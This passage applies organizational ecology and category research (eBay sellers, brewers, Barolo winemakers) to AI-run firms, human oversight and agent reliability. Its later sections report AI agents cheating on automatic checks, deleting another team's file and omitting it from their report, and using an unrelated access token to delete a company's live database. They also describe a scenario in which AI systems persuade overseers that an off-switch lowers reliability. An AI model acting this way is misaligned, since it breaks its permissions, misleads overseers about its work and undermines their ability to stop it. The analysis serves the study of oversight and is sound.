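A producer in several categories may be less successful because its work is worse. Hsu and colleagues assume that producers have limited time and money, so effort spent learning one category's tastes can't be spent on another's. Alternatively, the work may be just as good, but the audience doubts that the producer belongs in the category. A firm that wants to change category can fix poor work by hiring specialists, but a doubtful audience may not notice the improvement.

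Hsu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 1,444 eBay auctions that ended on August 31, 2001. The auctions covered 23 categories, including dolls, model trains, digital cameras and Elvis memorabilia, and about half ended in a sale. Sellers active in two or more categories that day had about 44% lower odds of a sale than those active in one, for example a 36% chance instead of 50%.

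These sellers also seem to have put less care into their listings. They were less likely to state an item's condition in its title or to use abbreviations that collectors know, such as "NIB" for "new in box." Stating the condition made a sale more likely. But when Hsu and colleagues adjusted for both title features, the reduction in the odds of a sale fell only from 44% to 42%. If carelessness explains the rest, it must have been in things they did not measure, such as item descriptions and starting prices.

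The best evidence for the audience's role comes from sellers' histories. Sellers who had worked in several categories over the previous 17 months also sold less, even if they had since specialized. Hsu and colleagues compared categories by the share of bidders whose usernames referred to the category, such as "elvis*fan" or "trainman1," and took a high share as a sign that buyers identified with what they collected. The table applies their coefficients to a seller who would have a 50% chance of a sale if they had worked in only one category.

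| Bidders whose usernames refer to the category | Chance of a sale with a history in several categories |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 8% (average) | 38% |
| 20% (highest) | 22% |

A mixed history cut the chance of a sale by more than half where buyers identified with the category, but did no harm where they did not. Being active in several categories on the day of the auction did harm in both kinds of market, which fits the idea that divided attention leads to poorer work everywhere. Sellers' experience and their number of repeat customers did not explain the pattern.

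These figures are imprecise, because the estimate for usernames is barely statistically significant. Sellers with mixed histories also used fewer collectors' abbreviations in the categories where buyers identified most strongly, so some of the penalty there may still reflect a lack of expertise. Both explanations are probably partly right.

These results show how a firm might lose customers by blurring its identity, but none of them measures how often firms survive that loss. A film is a single project, and an eBay seller who fails to sell a doll can list it again the next week.

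### Brewers and winemakers

Industrial brewers' attempts to sell craft beer are a well-known case of an audience refusing to accept a producer in a new category. The number of American brewing firms rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002), and nearly all the newcomers were microbreweries. Anheuser-Busch and Miller repeatedly tried to enter this market. Hsu and colleagues, citing a 2000 study by Glenn Carroll and Anand Swaminathan, report that the two companies never made a convincing case that they were also microbrewers.

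Beer drinkers judged whether a company was a craft brewer partly by its size and production methods, so a large brewer could copy the taste of a craft beer and still fail. The two companies, however, kept mass-producing beer while adding a craft identity to their industrial one. Their failure shows how hard it is to pass as something else, but we can't tell from it what would have happened to a large brewer that really became a small one.

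Winemakers in Barolo and Barbaresco, in northwest Italy, faced a choice between aging their wine in large old casks, as traditional producers did, and using small barrels of new oak, as modernists did. Each group claimed that its wine was the proper Barolo. Negro, Hannan and colleagues (2007) describe how the rise of modernism provoked a movement to preserve traditional methods. The movement defined authenticity as keeping to the rules of the genre, and it succeeded even though market forces seemed certain to replace tradition.

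Some traditional producers moved partway and belonged to both camps. In *Category Reinterpretation and Defection* (2011), Giacomo Negro, Hannan and Hayagreeva Rao argued that the history of these partial defectors challenges the identity of the producers who stayed, which discourages further change. Their analysis of the two wines supported the argument. If they are right, the first few firms to leave an old category may make the others more determined to defend it instead of prompting them to follow.

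Judging by prices, those who stayed do not seem to have suffered for it in the long run. Emory Business (2022) reports that prices for the two styles of Barolo converged shortly before 2015 and that both had risen steadily. It also suggests that the dispute helped all producers by clarifying the boundary between the styles. In Alsace, by contrast, winemakers understood their own styles but critics and shoppers found them confusing, and the wines had trouble selling abroad, especially in English-speaking countries.

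Average prices do not measure what an individual winery lost by switching styles. A winery that switched might have lost its old customers and taken years to find new ones, while the average price of both styles kept rising.

### Old labels on new work

An audience may also fail to notice that a producer has changed. Earlier researchers thought producers struggle to change category because people presume they lack the necessary skills. In *The Stickiness of Category Labels*, Balázs Kovács, Hsu and Amanda Sharkey argued that producers also struggle because people tend to keep applying the categories they already associate with a producer.

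*Label mismatch makes change hard*, in W. P. Carey Magazine, describes how researchers tested this on books. They used an algorithm to predict each book's genre from its publisher's synopsis, then compared the prediction with the genres that readers assigned. If a horror writer publishes a romance, readers are likely to label it horror, especially if they have read the writer's earlier books. A good romance may then disappoint them because it is not frightening.

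People who knew the earlier books were more likely to use the old label, even though they were reading the same text as everyone else. Mistakes by the algorithm would not easily explain that difference. Readers might still sometimes be right where the algorithm is wrong, since a horror writer's romance may well contain some horror that the synopsis leaves out.

This result complicates the idea that a core change puts a firm back in the position of a new one. Unlike a new firm, which has no label, a firm that has changed may have the wrong one, and its most loyal customers are the most likely to apply it. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Navigating the Sticky Terrain of Creative Shifts* extends the point to artists and people who change careers. A firm can avoid the problem by selling its new product under a new name, but it then gives up the reputation attached to the old name.

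### When mixing categories does no harm

Whether people object to a firm that mixes categories depends partly on what they want from it. Pontikes (2012), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, distinguished audiences that use existing market labels to find and judge products from those that help make new markets. Customers are usually in the first group and find firms with ambiguous labels less appealing. Venture capitalists, who hope to profit from markets that do not exist yet, are more likely to prefer ambiguous firms. A vague description could therefore help a start-up attract investors but put off customers.

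*Hybrid Vigor* (2016), a study of venture capital in carbon nanotechnology, found that investors could reward or punish start-ups for combining science with technology, depending on how the start-ups did it. People seem to treat one category as the main one and the other as a modifier, much as they understand a "houseboat" as a kind of boat. This may have helped the liberal arts colleges that added vocational programs without losing students, because people could still see them as colleges with something extra.

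BI Norwegian Business School (2026) makes a similar point about choosing the second category. Viewers learn little about *The Pianist* from the label "drama," but adding "war" lets them know what to expect. "Jazz-rock" likewise describes a record better than "jazz-experimental." A firm that has to mix categories should therefore do better if the one it adds has a clear meaning.

Expectations also vary within an industry. Linköping University's *Cultural categories and success* describes a study of 2,971 films released in the United States from 1997 to 2010. Audiences did not penalize independent films for mixing genres, apparently because they had looser expectations of these films, but expensive studio films tended to flop when they combined genres rarely found together. People also care less about labels when they choose by purpose. In the laboratory and online studies reported in *Evaluating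 Ambiguous Offerings*, people rated ambiguous products more highly when they thought about what they wanted to achieve than when they compared them with a typical member of a category.

Some categories are also so narrow that crossing between them doesn't matter. Hsu and colleagues discuss a fruit seller who sells only one kind of apple. Adding oranges and bananas would take little extra skill and wouldn't confuse shoppers, who already think of all three as fruit.

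### Does handing work to AI break an expectation?

Under this theory, a firm that hands work to AI loses support only if its audience had assumed that people did the work. A psychotherapist's client probably assumes this. A company that pays for payroll processing may never have thought about who does the work, so replacing the payroll clerks with AI would not violate a code.

Pólos and colleagues also count a change as a violation only when the audience perceives it, so a lender that lets an AI system approve its loans without telling borrowers loses nothing until they find out. This gives firms a reason to hide the change. A rule requiring disclosure could therefore increase what firms lose by handing decisions to AI, even if it did not restrict the use of AI.

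If customers object to who does the work, as beer drinkers did, an AI-run firm may not win them over even with better service. The eBay results suggest this objection will be strongest where buyers' identities are tied to the product, as with art or handmade goods, and weak where they only want the job done. Researchers could measure the objection by offering people identical work and telling only some of them that AI produced it.

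The expectation of human control can also disappear. If most lenders hand their decisions to AI, borrowers will come to assume that a machine decides, and a lender that switches later won't surprise them. Pólos and colleagues expected a code to lose its force once no organization had followed it for long enough. A few firms could preserve the expectation by continuing to meet it. They would have a better chance if, like the traditional winemakers of Barolo, they made human control a category that customers could recognize and ask for by name.

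## Does selection for accountability favor human control?

Customers' expectations are one reason selection might favor human control. Accountability could be a broader one, because Hannan and Freeman assumed that selection favors accountable organizations throughout modern societies. If a firm needed people in control to be accountable, their theory would predict that firms under human control outlast those run by AI.

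In the 1984 paper, accountability requires only a consistent record of resources and decisions, and the paper never mentions human control. To conclude that selection for accountability favors human control, we must also assume that a firm's audiences want more than a good record.

### Three meanings of accountability

People use "accountability" for at least three things, which the table separates for a lender whose AI system decides on loans.

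| Meaning | What the lender needs | Selected in the 1984 theory? | Possible without human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-giving | Records and consistent rules that explain a refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Answerability | A person or company that bears the consequences of a wrongful refusal | Only if audiences demand it | Partly, since the company can pay damages |
| Power to intervene | A person with the knowledge, time and authority to reverse the refusal | Only if audiences demand it | No |

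A firm can have one of these without the others. A government minister may resign over a mistake by officials she never met, answering for a decision she could not have stopped.

Software may be better than people at giving accounts. It can log every input and every version of the rules, while a credit officer may not remember in June why he refused a loan in March. The reasons an AI system gives may differ from what produced its decision, but even a dishonest account meets the 1984 definition. Selection for account-giving alone seems neutral between people and machines, or slightly in favor of machines.

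Selection for reliability could even favor firms that give people less power to intervene. Suppose a system gets 20 of every 1,000 loan decisions wrong. If officers correct 10 of these errors but also reverse 15 sound decisions, the number of errors rises to 25. Which applicants are harmed will also depend on the officer on duty. Intervention makes a firm more reliable only if the people who step in are usually right.

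### Who demands an answerable party?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, over wrong advice from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's advice. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it.

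The ruling comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. Even if every court followed it, companies would be responsible for their chatbots but could still run them unsupervised. If a chatbot held a million conversations a year and one in 10,000 led to an award of C$800, the airline would pay C$80,000, far less than the cost of staff to check every conversation.

Financial reporting law makes particular people answerable. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must certify its reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. They must also vouch for the company's internal controls, so they have good reason to want those controls to work. But they may still certify figures that one program compiled and another checked.

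The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. Firms that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028 and withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It also compensates people for harms such as injury and property damage, so it would not help someone whose loan application a machine wrongly refused.

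Insurers could favor human control without any new law, by charging firms more if they lack it. Some have instead chosen to avoid the risk altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI losses from general liability cover. An exclusion that applies whether or not a person checked the AI's output gives firms no direct reward for checking.

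Exclusions may still matter for survival. Insurance turns a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss into a steady premium of perhaps $60,000 a year. A firm without coverage saves the premium, but if it could not absorb the loss, it faces a small chance of ruin every year and has a reason to use AI more cautiously.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling insurance against chatbot errors through Lloyd's of London. The policy pays when a system performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. This rewards reliability, which a firm might achieve with or without people in control.

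### Is poorly controlled AI bad for business?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people and organizations will keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

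Firms have a commercial reason to keep AI under human control, since they lose money when nobody catches its mistakes. This pressure should be strongest where people can easily trace a harm to a company, as with a car crash. It should be much weaker for social media companies, because it is hard to prove that a particular platform caused a particular harm.

The robotaxi company Cruise faced this pressure. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended its permits, partly because regulators believed that Cruise had withheld information about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A misleading account may satisfy the 1984 definition, but it can be disastrous for a firm once its audience realizes the account is misleading.

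However, Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding, and its cars have no driver either. The market rewarded the company with better-controlled cars, without requiring a person to approve each driving decision. Waymo is still under human control in the sense that its managers and engineers can stop the cars and are accountable for them. The commercial argument therefore supports human control of the firm much more strongly than human approval of everyday decisions.

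In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on changes in people and organizations than on what AI can do. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote.

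Slow adoption would delay the loss of human control but might not prevent it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) bases its argument about jobs on the time firms need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation. A firm might take 20 years to do all this and still end up with no human in control.

An example from Kapoor and colleagues is better evidence for lasting selection. They criticize people for resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Wise or not, this resistance suggests that some audiences will favor people even when machines perform better.

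Selection also depends on which kinds of firm exist. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI could be developed to help teams of people, but that too much research aims to replace them. If developers build few good tools for human-AI teams, firms that keep people involved might fail for lack of those tools, even if better-equipped teams could have beaten full automation.

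### How could competition remove human control?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to work against human control. They argue that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive.

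They describe several pressures that would add to this disadvantage. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert needs years of training, so investors will prefer firms that can grow without hiring. Employers must also comply with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI. Finally, firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. This could weaken oversight well before automation is complete, because a firm that has stopped training credit officers will eventually have nobody able to judge the system's loans.

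Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines how oversight might disappear inside a company. At first, people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and may give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose to competitors that make them. In this story, some AI systems also persuade their overseers that an off-switch makes the system less reliable.

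Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, presents the story as speculative. He argues more generally that natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Firms plausibly meet the first two conditions, since they differ in how much oversight they have and structural inertia helps them keep the same level over time. The dispute is over whether firms with less oversight do better.

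His argument is also mainly about selection among AI systems, which can produce different results from selection among firms. An AI system that breaks the law to raise profits might ruin the first firm that uses it but still spread if other firms copy it before the damage appears.

Selection within firms can work against selection between them. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) separates the two with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to competition between groups and a part due to changes within them. The invented example below applies this to oversight.

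Two hypothetical lenders each have a budget of 100. The careful lender spends 80 on teams whose decisions a person properly reviews, and the careless one spends 20, so half of all spending goes to reviewed teams. Audiences reward the careful lender, whose budget grows to 110 while its rival's shrinks to 90. If both lenders kept dividing their budgets the same way, the reviewed share would rise to 53%. But managers in both firms increase the budgets of unreviewed teams, which are cheaper, by 20% relative to those of reviewed teams. The reviewed share then stays at about 50%, even though the careful lender has grown and its rival has shrunk.

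### Who does the selecting?

The commercial argument for human control depends on customers, courts and regulators being able to trace harm to a firm and make it pay. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on investors and on competition over cost and speed. Both views could be right, but for different industries. A hospital that removes its doctors' control over treatment has to satisfy licensing bodies and frightened patients, while a financial trading firm may mostly need to be fast.

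The larger disagreement is over whether today's selectors will keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that about 60% of GDP pays for labor. If AI replaces much of that labor, people will have less money to reward the firms they prefer. Firms that profit from AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

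For example, suppose that borrowers who insist on a human decision account for 30% of spending on loans, and that a lender under human control needs 20% of the market to cover its costs. The lender can survive by serving these borrowers. If their spending then halves while everyone else's stays the same, their share drops to 15 / 85, or about 18%, and the lender fails even though these borrowers' preferences have not changed.

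Hannan and Freeman's theory cannot settle this dispute because it takes the audiences' demand for accountability as given. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people could still catch serious errors that AI missed, many firms would continue to profit from human oversight. But even Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

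### Oversight as ceremony

Human oversight might also survive in name only. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, but keep them separate from the actual work. They called this decoupling. A school may check its teachers' certificates carefully but rarely inspect what happens in lessons. Meyer and Rowan thought such conformity helps an organization survive whether or not it makes the work more efficient.

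The American health insurer Cigna may have had a review process of this kind. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

People in such positions can end up taking the blame. Madeleine Elish called them "moral crumple zones" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors, although reliance on automation had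 left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Medsker and Virmani similarly warn that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on the hidden work of data annotators, content moderators and junior operators, who may be exposed to liability.

Laws that require human oversight may encourage oversight that is only ceremonial. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. People often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong and override it when it is right. The policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm look acceptable while shifting responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposed that before using a system, agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee it effectively.

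A ceremonial review can be the cheapest way to satisfy an audience that sees only the paperwork. Suppose a real review costs a lender 8% of its revenue, a ceremonial one costs 1%, and having no review drives away customers worth 5%. The lender does best with the ceremonial review. If exposure would cost it 70% of a year's revenue, the ceremonial review remains cheaper than the real one until the chance of exposure exceeds 10% a year. Selection for accountability could then preserve the reviewer's job but remove the control it was supposed to provide.

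### How could an outsider tell control from ceremony?

The most obvious measure, how often reviewers overrule the AI, is hard to interpret. A reviewer who overrules one decision in 1,000 may be approving almost everything without looking, or may be supervising a system that rarely makes mistakes.

An auditor could get a clearer answer by planting 50 loans that the lender should refuse among a month's approvals. If reviewers catch 40 of them and block few sound loans, they have real influence over the outcome, but if they catch only two, the review is mostly ceremonial, however the firm documents it.

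An auditor could also order a shutdown without warning to test whether anyone can stop the system, how long it takes, and whether the firm can keep working. If the firm would collapse within an hour, nobody would dare to order a real shutdown. The auditor could also ask what happened to employees who overruled the system. If they missed their targets or lost promotions as a result, their colleagues probably learned to approve everything.

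EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied credit scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

To find out what selection favors, researchers would have to run such tests on many firms and record which ones failed. They would need to test them before any got into trouble, since a struggling firm may cut its reviewers first. If firms with working oversight failed less often than similar firms with ceremonial oversight, that would be good evidence that selection favors real control. If both groups failed at the same rate, and firms with no oversight failed more often, the appearance of control, rather than real control, would be helping firms survive.

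## Can AI-run operations be reliable and reproducible enough to survive selection?

In an AI-run operation, AI systems make ordinary business decisions without a person approving each one. Some audiences will want a person to answer for the operation's mistakes. Even where they don't, the operation has to pass the tests in Hannan and Freeman's theory. Its work must vary little in quality and timing, its structure must stay nearly the same from day to day, and it must be able to document what it did. Firms run by people often fail these tests too, so an AI-run operation only has to do about as well as its rivals.

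### Success on average and success every time

A system that completes 95% of its tasks has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing ten independent tasks without an error.

| Success rate on one task | Ten in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The last column matters for a long process that a single error can spoil, such as closing a company's accounts. If a reviewer catches and corrects four of every five errors, a 95% success rate becomes 99%, and the chance of completing ten tasks without an error rises from 60% to 90%.

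AI systems often get the same questions wrong each time, but the table is calculated as if errors were random. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents on satellite images, ran each of 12 models three times on 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right answer 89% of the time. It was right all three times on 85% of the questions, compared with about 70% if its errors had been random. It got 20 questions wrong all three times. A firm cannot catch such errors by asking the system again, but it can find them with a test and send questions of that kind to a person.

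*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. One of the weaker models scored 19% by that measure.

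These scores probably understate how dependable the models are on ordinary easy work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong in a trial. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

### Are agents becoming more reliable?

An agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools, can go wrong in more ways than a system that only answers questions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four parts:

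- consistency, or whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike;
- robustness, or whether the agent copes with a broken tool or a reworded instruction;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Agents usually recovered from broken tools, but many could still fail when someone worded the same request differently.

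The way Rabanser and colleagues score consistency affects this result. A task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. A new model that completes a hard task four times in five therefore scores lower on it than an old model that always fails.

That fits the 1984 definition of reliability as low variance rather than a high average. But customers also have a minimum standard, which the old model never met. The overall score also leaves out safety, where the newest models broke rules much less often. So the flat trend is good evidence that agents are still erratic, but it understates how much more useful they have become.

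Erratic work matters less when someone checks it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output first, but unacceptable when it works alone. They think human review helps explain why coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability.

### Work that only looks finished

A success rate can also include runs in which the agent cheated, or "reward hacked," by satisfying an automatic check without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table includes some results from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

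| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

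The estimates are too imprecise to rank the best models with certainty (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Two firms could therefore buy agents that look similar and get very different amounts of hidden bad work.

Even an agent with the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% of runs, has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. Everyday work may offer fewer tempting shortcuts than Gray Swan's scenarios, which would make the real figure lower.

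Cheating also makes it harder for a firm to tell whether an agent is ready to work alone. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warned that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the test. A firm that tries out an agent on sample work could be misled in the same way unless someone inspects the work itself.

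### Rare disasters

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses depend on. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed. It searched the company's code without asking for help, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume.

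The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups on the same volume. PocketOS and its customers spent about 30 hours in crisis. Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, reports that the data loss was temporary and also blames questionable cloud infrastructure.

A careless employee with the same token could have done the same damage. PocketOS was vulnerable because the token allowed deletion of live data and the backups were stored with that data. But nobody can step in during a nine-second accident, so a firm that uses agents has to limit their permissions beforehand. Such accidents may also be common. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *I broke something* that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

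*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign but a few are catastrophic. The best-known collection of complaints, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, shows the same pattern. Of its 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from public posts, about 79% describe negligible or minor harm and 3.4% describe severe harm.

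Nobody has verified these reports, and an AI system rated their severity. People are also more likely to post about an agent that deleted a database than about one that worked without problems, so the collection cannot show how often agents fail.

Rare disasters matter more when a firm completes more tasks. Suppose that one task in a million ruins the firm, whoever does it. A firm whose staff complete 2,000 tasks a year faces a 0.2% yearly chance of ruin, but a firm whose agents complete 200,000 faces 18%. To be as safe as its rival, the AI-run firm would need a rate of ruinous errors 100 times lower, and its average success rate is almost no help in judging whether it has achieved that.

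### When many firms use the same model

Hannan and Freeman claimed that organizations vary less than temporary groups do, both across producers and over time. AI could reduce the first kind of variation without reducing the second. If 100 lenders use the same model, a borrower will get much the same treatment from any of them, but a flaw in the model can affect all 100 in the same week.

Suppose each of 100 lenders has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about five lenders fail in a typical year, and a year with 20 failures almost never happens. If the lenders always fail together, none fail in 19 years out of 20, and all 100 fail in the remaining year. Each lender's own risk is the same in both cases, so a regulator who examined the lenders one at a time would find no difference. Yet the yearly number of failures varies ten times as much when they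 fail together.

Using models from different developers should reduce this danger, but perhaps not by much. *CogGym* (2026) compared AI systems' judgments with people's judgments in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different developers, tended to match or differ from people on the same experiments. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models failed 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) on all three attempts.

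Some questions that every model fails may have wrong answer keys, so these failures do not always reveal a shared weakness. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. But the *CogGym* result includes experiments where both models did well, so faulty questions would not easily explain the whole pattern.

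Shared failures also limit selection. Selection removes a flaw when firms without it outlast firms with it. If every firm in an industry has the same flaw, no firm gains an advantage when it causes failures, and the industry may restart with the same model once the developer has fixed the flaw. A few firms that still relied on people would do well in a year when this happened, if they had survived the ordinary years before it.

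### Copying an organization

The case for AI-run operations is strongest on reproducibility. People leave, forget and fall ill, and the Silicon Valley start-ups in the Stanford project lost about 13% of their staff a year. A model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) can be copied exactly, and so can its written instructions, its permissions and the rules for which agent passes work to which.

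In a 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the ability to copy workers will be one of AI's main advantages over people. A firm could duplicate its best AI employee, including everything it had learned on the job, as many times as it could afford. A human firm that opens a new office has to hire strangers and hope they learn how the old office works.

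If Patel is right, copying an experienced team would remove much of the internal part of the liability of newness, because the copies would already know their roles. The new organization would still have to win over customers. Stored routines would also not fade with disuse, whereas Hannan and Freeman thought human routines do.

Models can also answer more consistently than people. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, people gave the same answer to reworded versions of a question about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time and the other eight 100%. The agents are probably more sensitive to wording because their tasks have many steps at which a small difference can grow, while a survey question needs only one short answer.

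A firm may not control the model it wants to copy, because most firms rent their models and the developer can update or retire them. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested the opinions of eight models, a model disagreed with its own earlier answers 13% of the time on average and with other models' answers 22% of the time. A forced switch would therefore change more answers than asking the same model again, but more than half of the disagreement would occur without a switch. Business decisions may vary more or less than these opinions did.

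A firm can avoid forced changes by downloading an open-weight model and keeping it for as long as it likes, but it then has to accept that model's faults. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

Even an unchanged model can give different results from identical instructions. Rabanser and colleagues removed deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed it, and outcomes still varied. One cause is rounding. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other customers are using the server. Over a long task, a small early difference can lead the agent to take different actions.

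Hannan and Freeman call an organization reproducible when its roles, authority and communication stay the same, and an AI-run firm can restore all of these from a file. It may therefore have a reproducible structure and still deliver uneven work.

Copying also challenges Hannan and Freeman's assumption that high reproducibility creates strong inertia. They were thinking of organizations run by people, who grow attached to arrangements and defend them. A firm that keeps its structure in files can edit them overnight, test the new version on last year's cases, and restore the old version if the new one fails. If this works, the firm could be both reliable and flexible, and selection for reliability would no longer favor inertia.

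But customers, contracts and other firms' systems still depend on the old arrangement, so a change can still set off a cascade. Agents that react to small differences in wording may also respond to an edited instruction in ways that tests on last year's cases did not reveal. An AI-run firm may be hard to understand even if it is easy to edit, and Hannan and colleagues expected change to be most dangerous where nobody can foresee its consequences.

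Exact copying also preserves mistakes. In March's simulation, an organization needed uninformed newcomers to keep up with a changing world, and a firm staffed by copies of an AI would need some substitute for them.

### Can a firm trust an agent's account of its work?

A complete log makes it easy to establish what an agent did. Establishing why is harder, because the agent's explanation is only more text from the same model. When PocketOS's founder asked the agent why it had deleted the database, as an account in the AI Incident Database describes, the log was better evidence than any reply the agent gave.

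An agent's estimate of its own success is also only partly useful. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates noticeably better than older models' did. But on the general assistant tasks, newer agents were not much better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. If an agent reports 80% confidence in every task and succeeds in 80% of them, its ratings are right on average but don't help a manager decide which tasks to check.

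An account can also leave out what matters most. In Gray Swan's shared-storage scenario, the agent deleted another team's file and finished without filing a report.

Under the 1984 definition, a consistent record that covered only the freed space could pass as a good account, and a manager who relied on it would conclude that the job had gone well. Employees also hide mistakes, and they don't leave a complete log.

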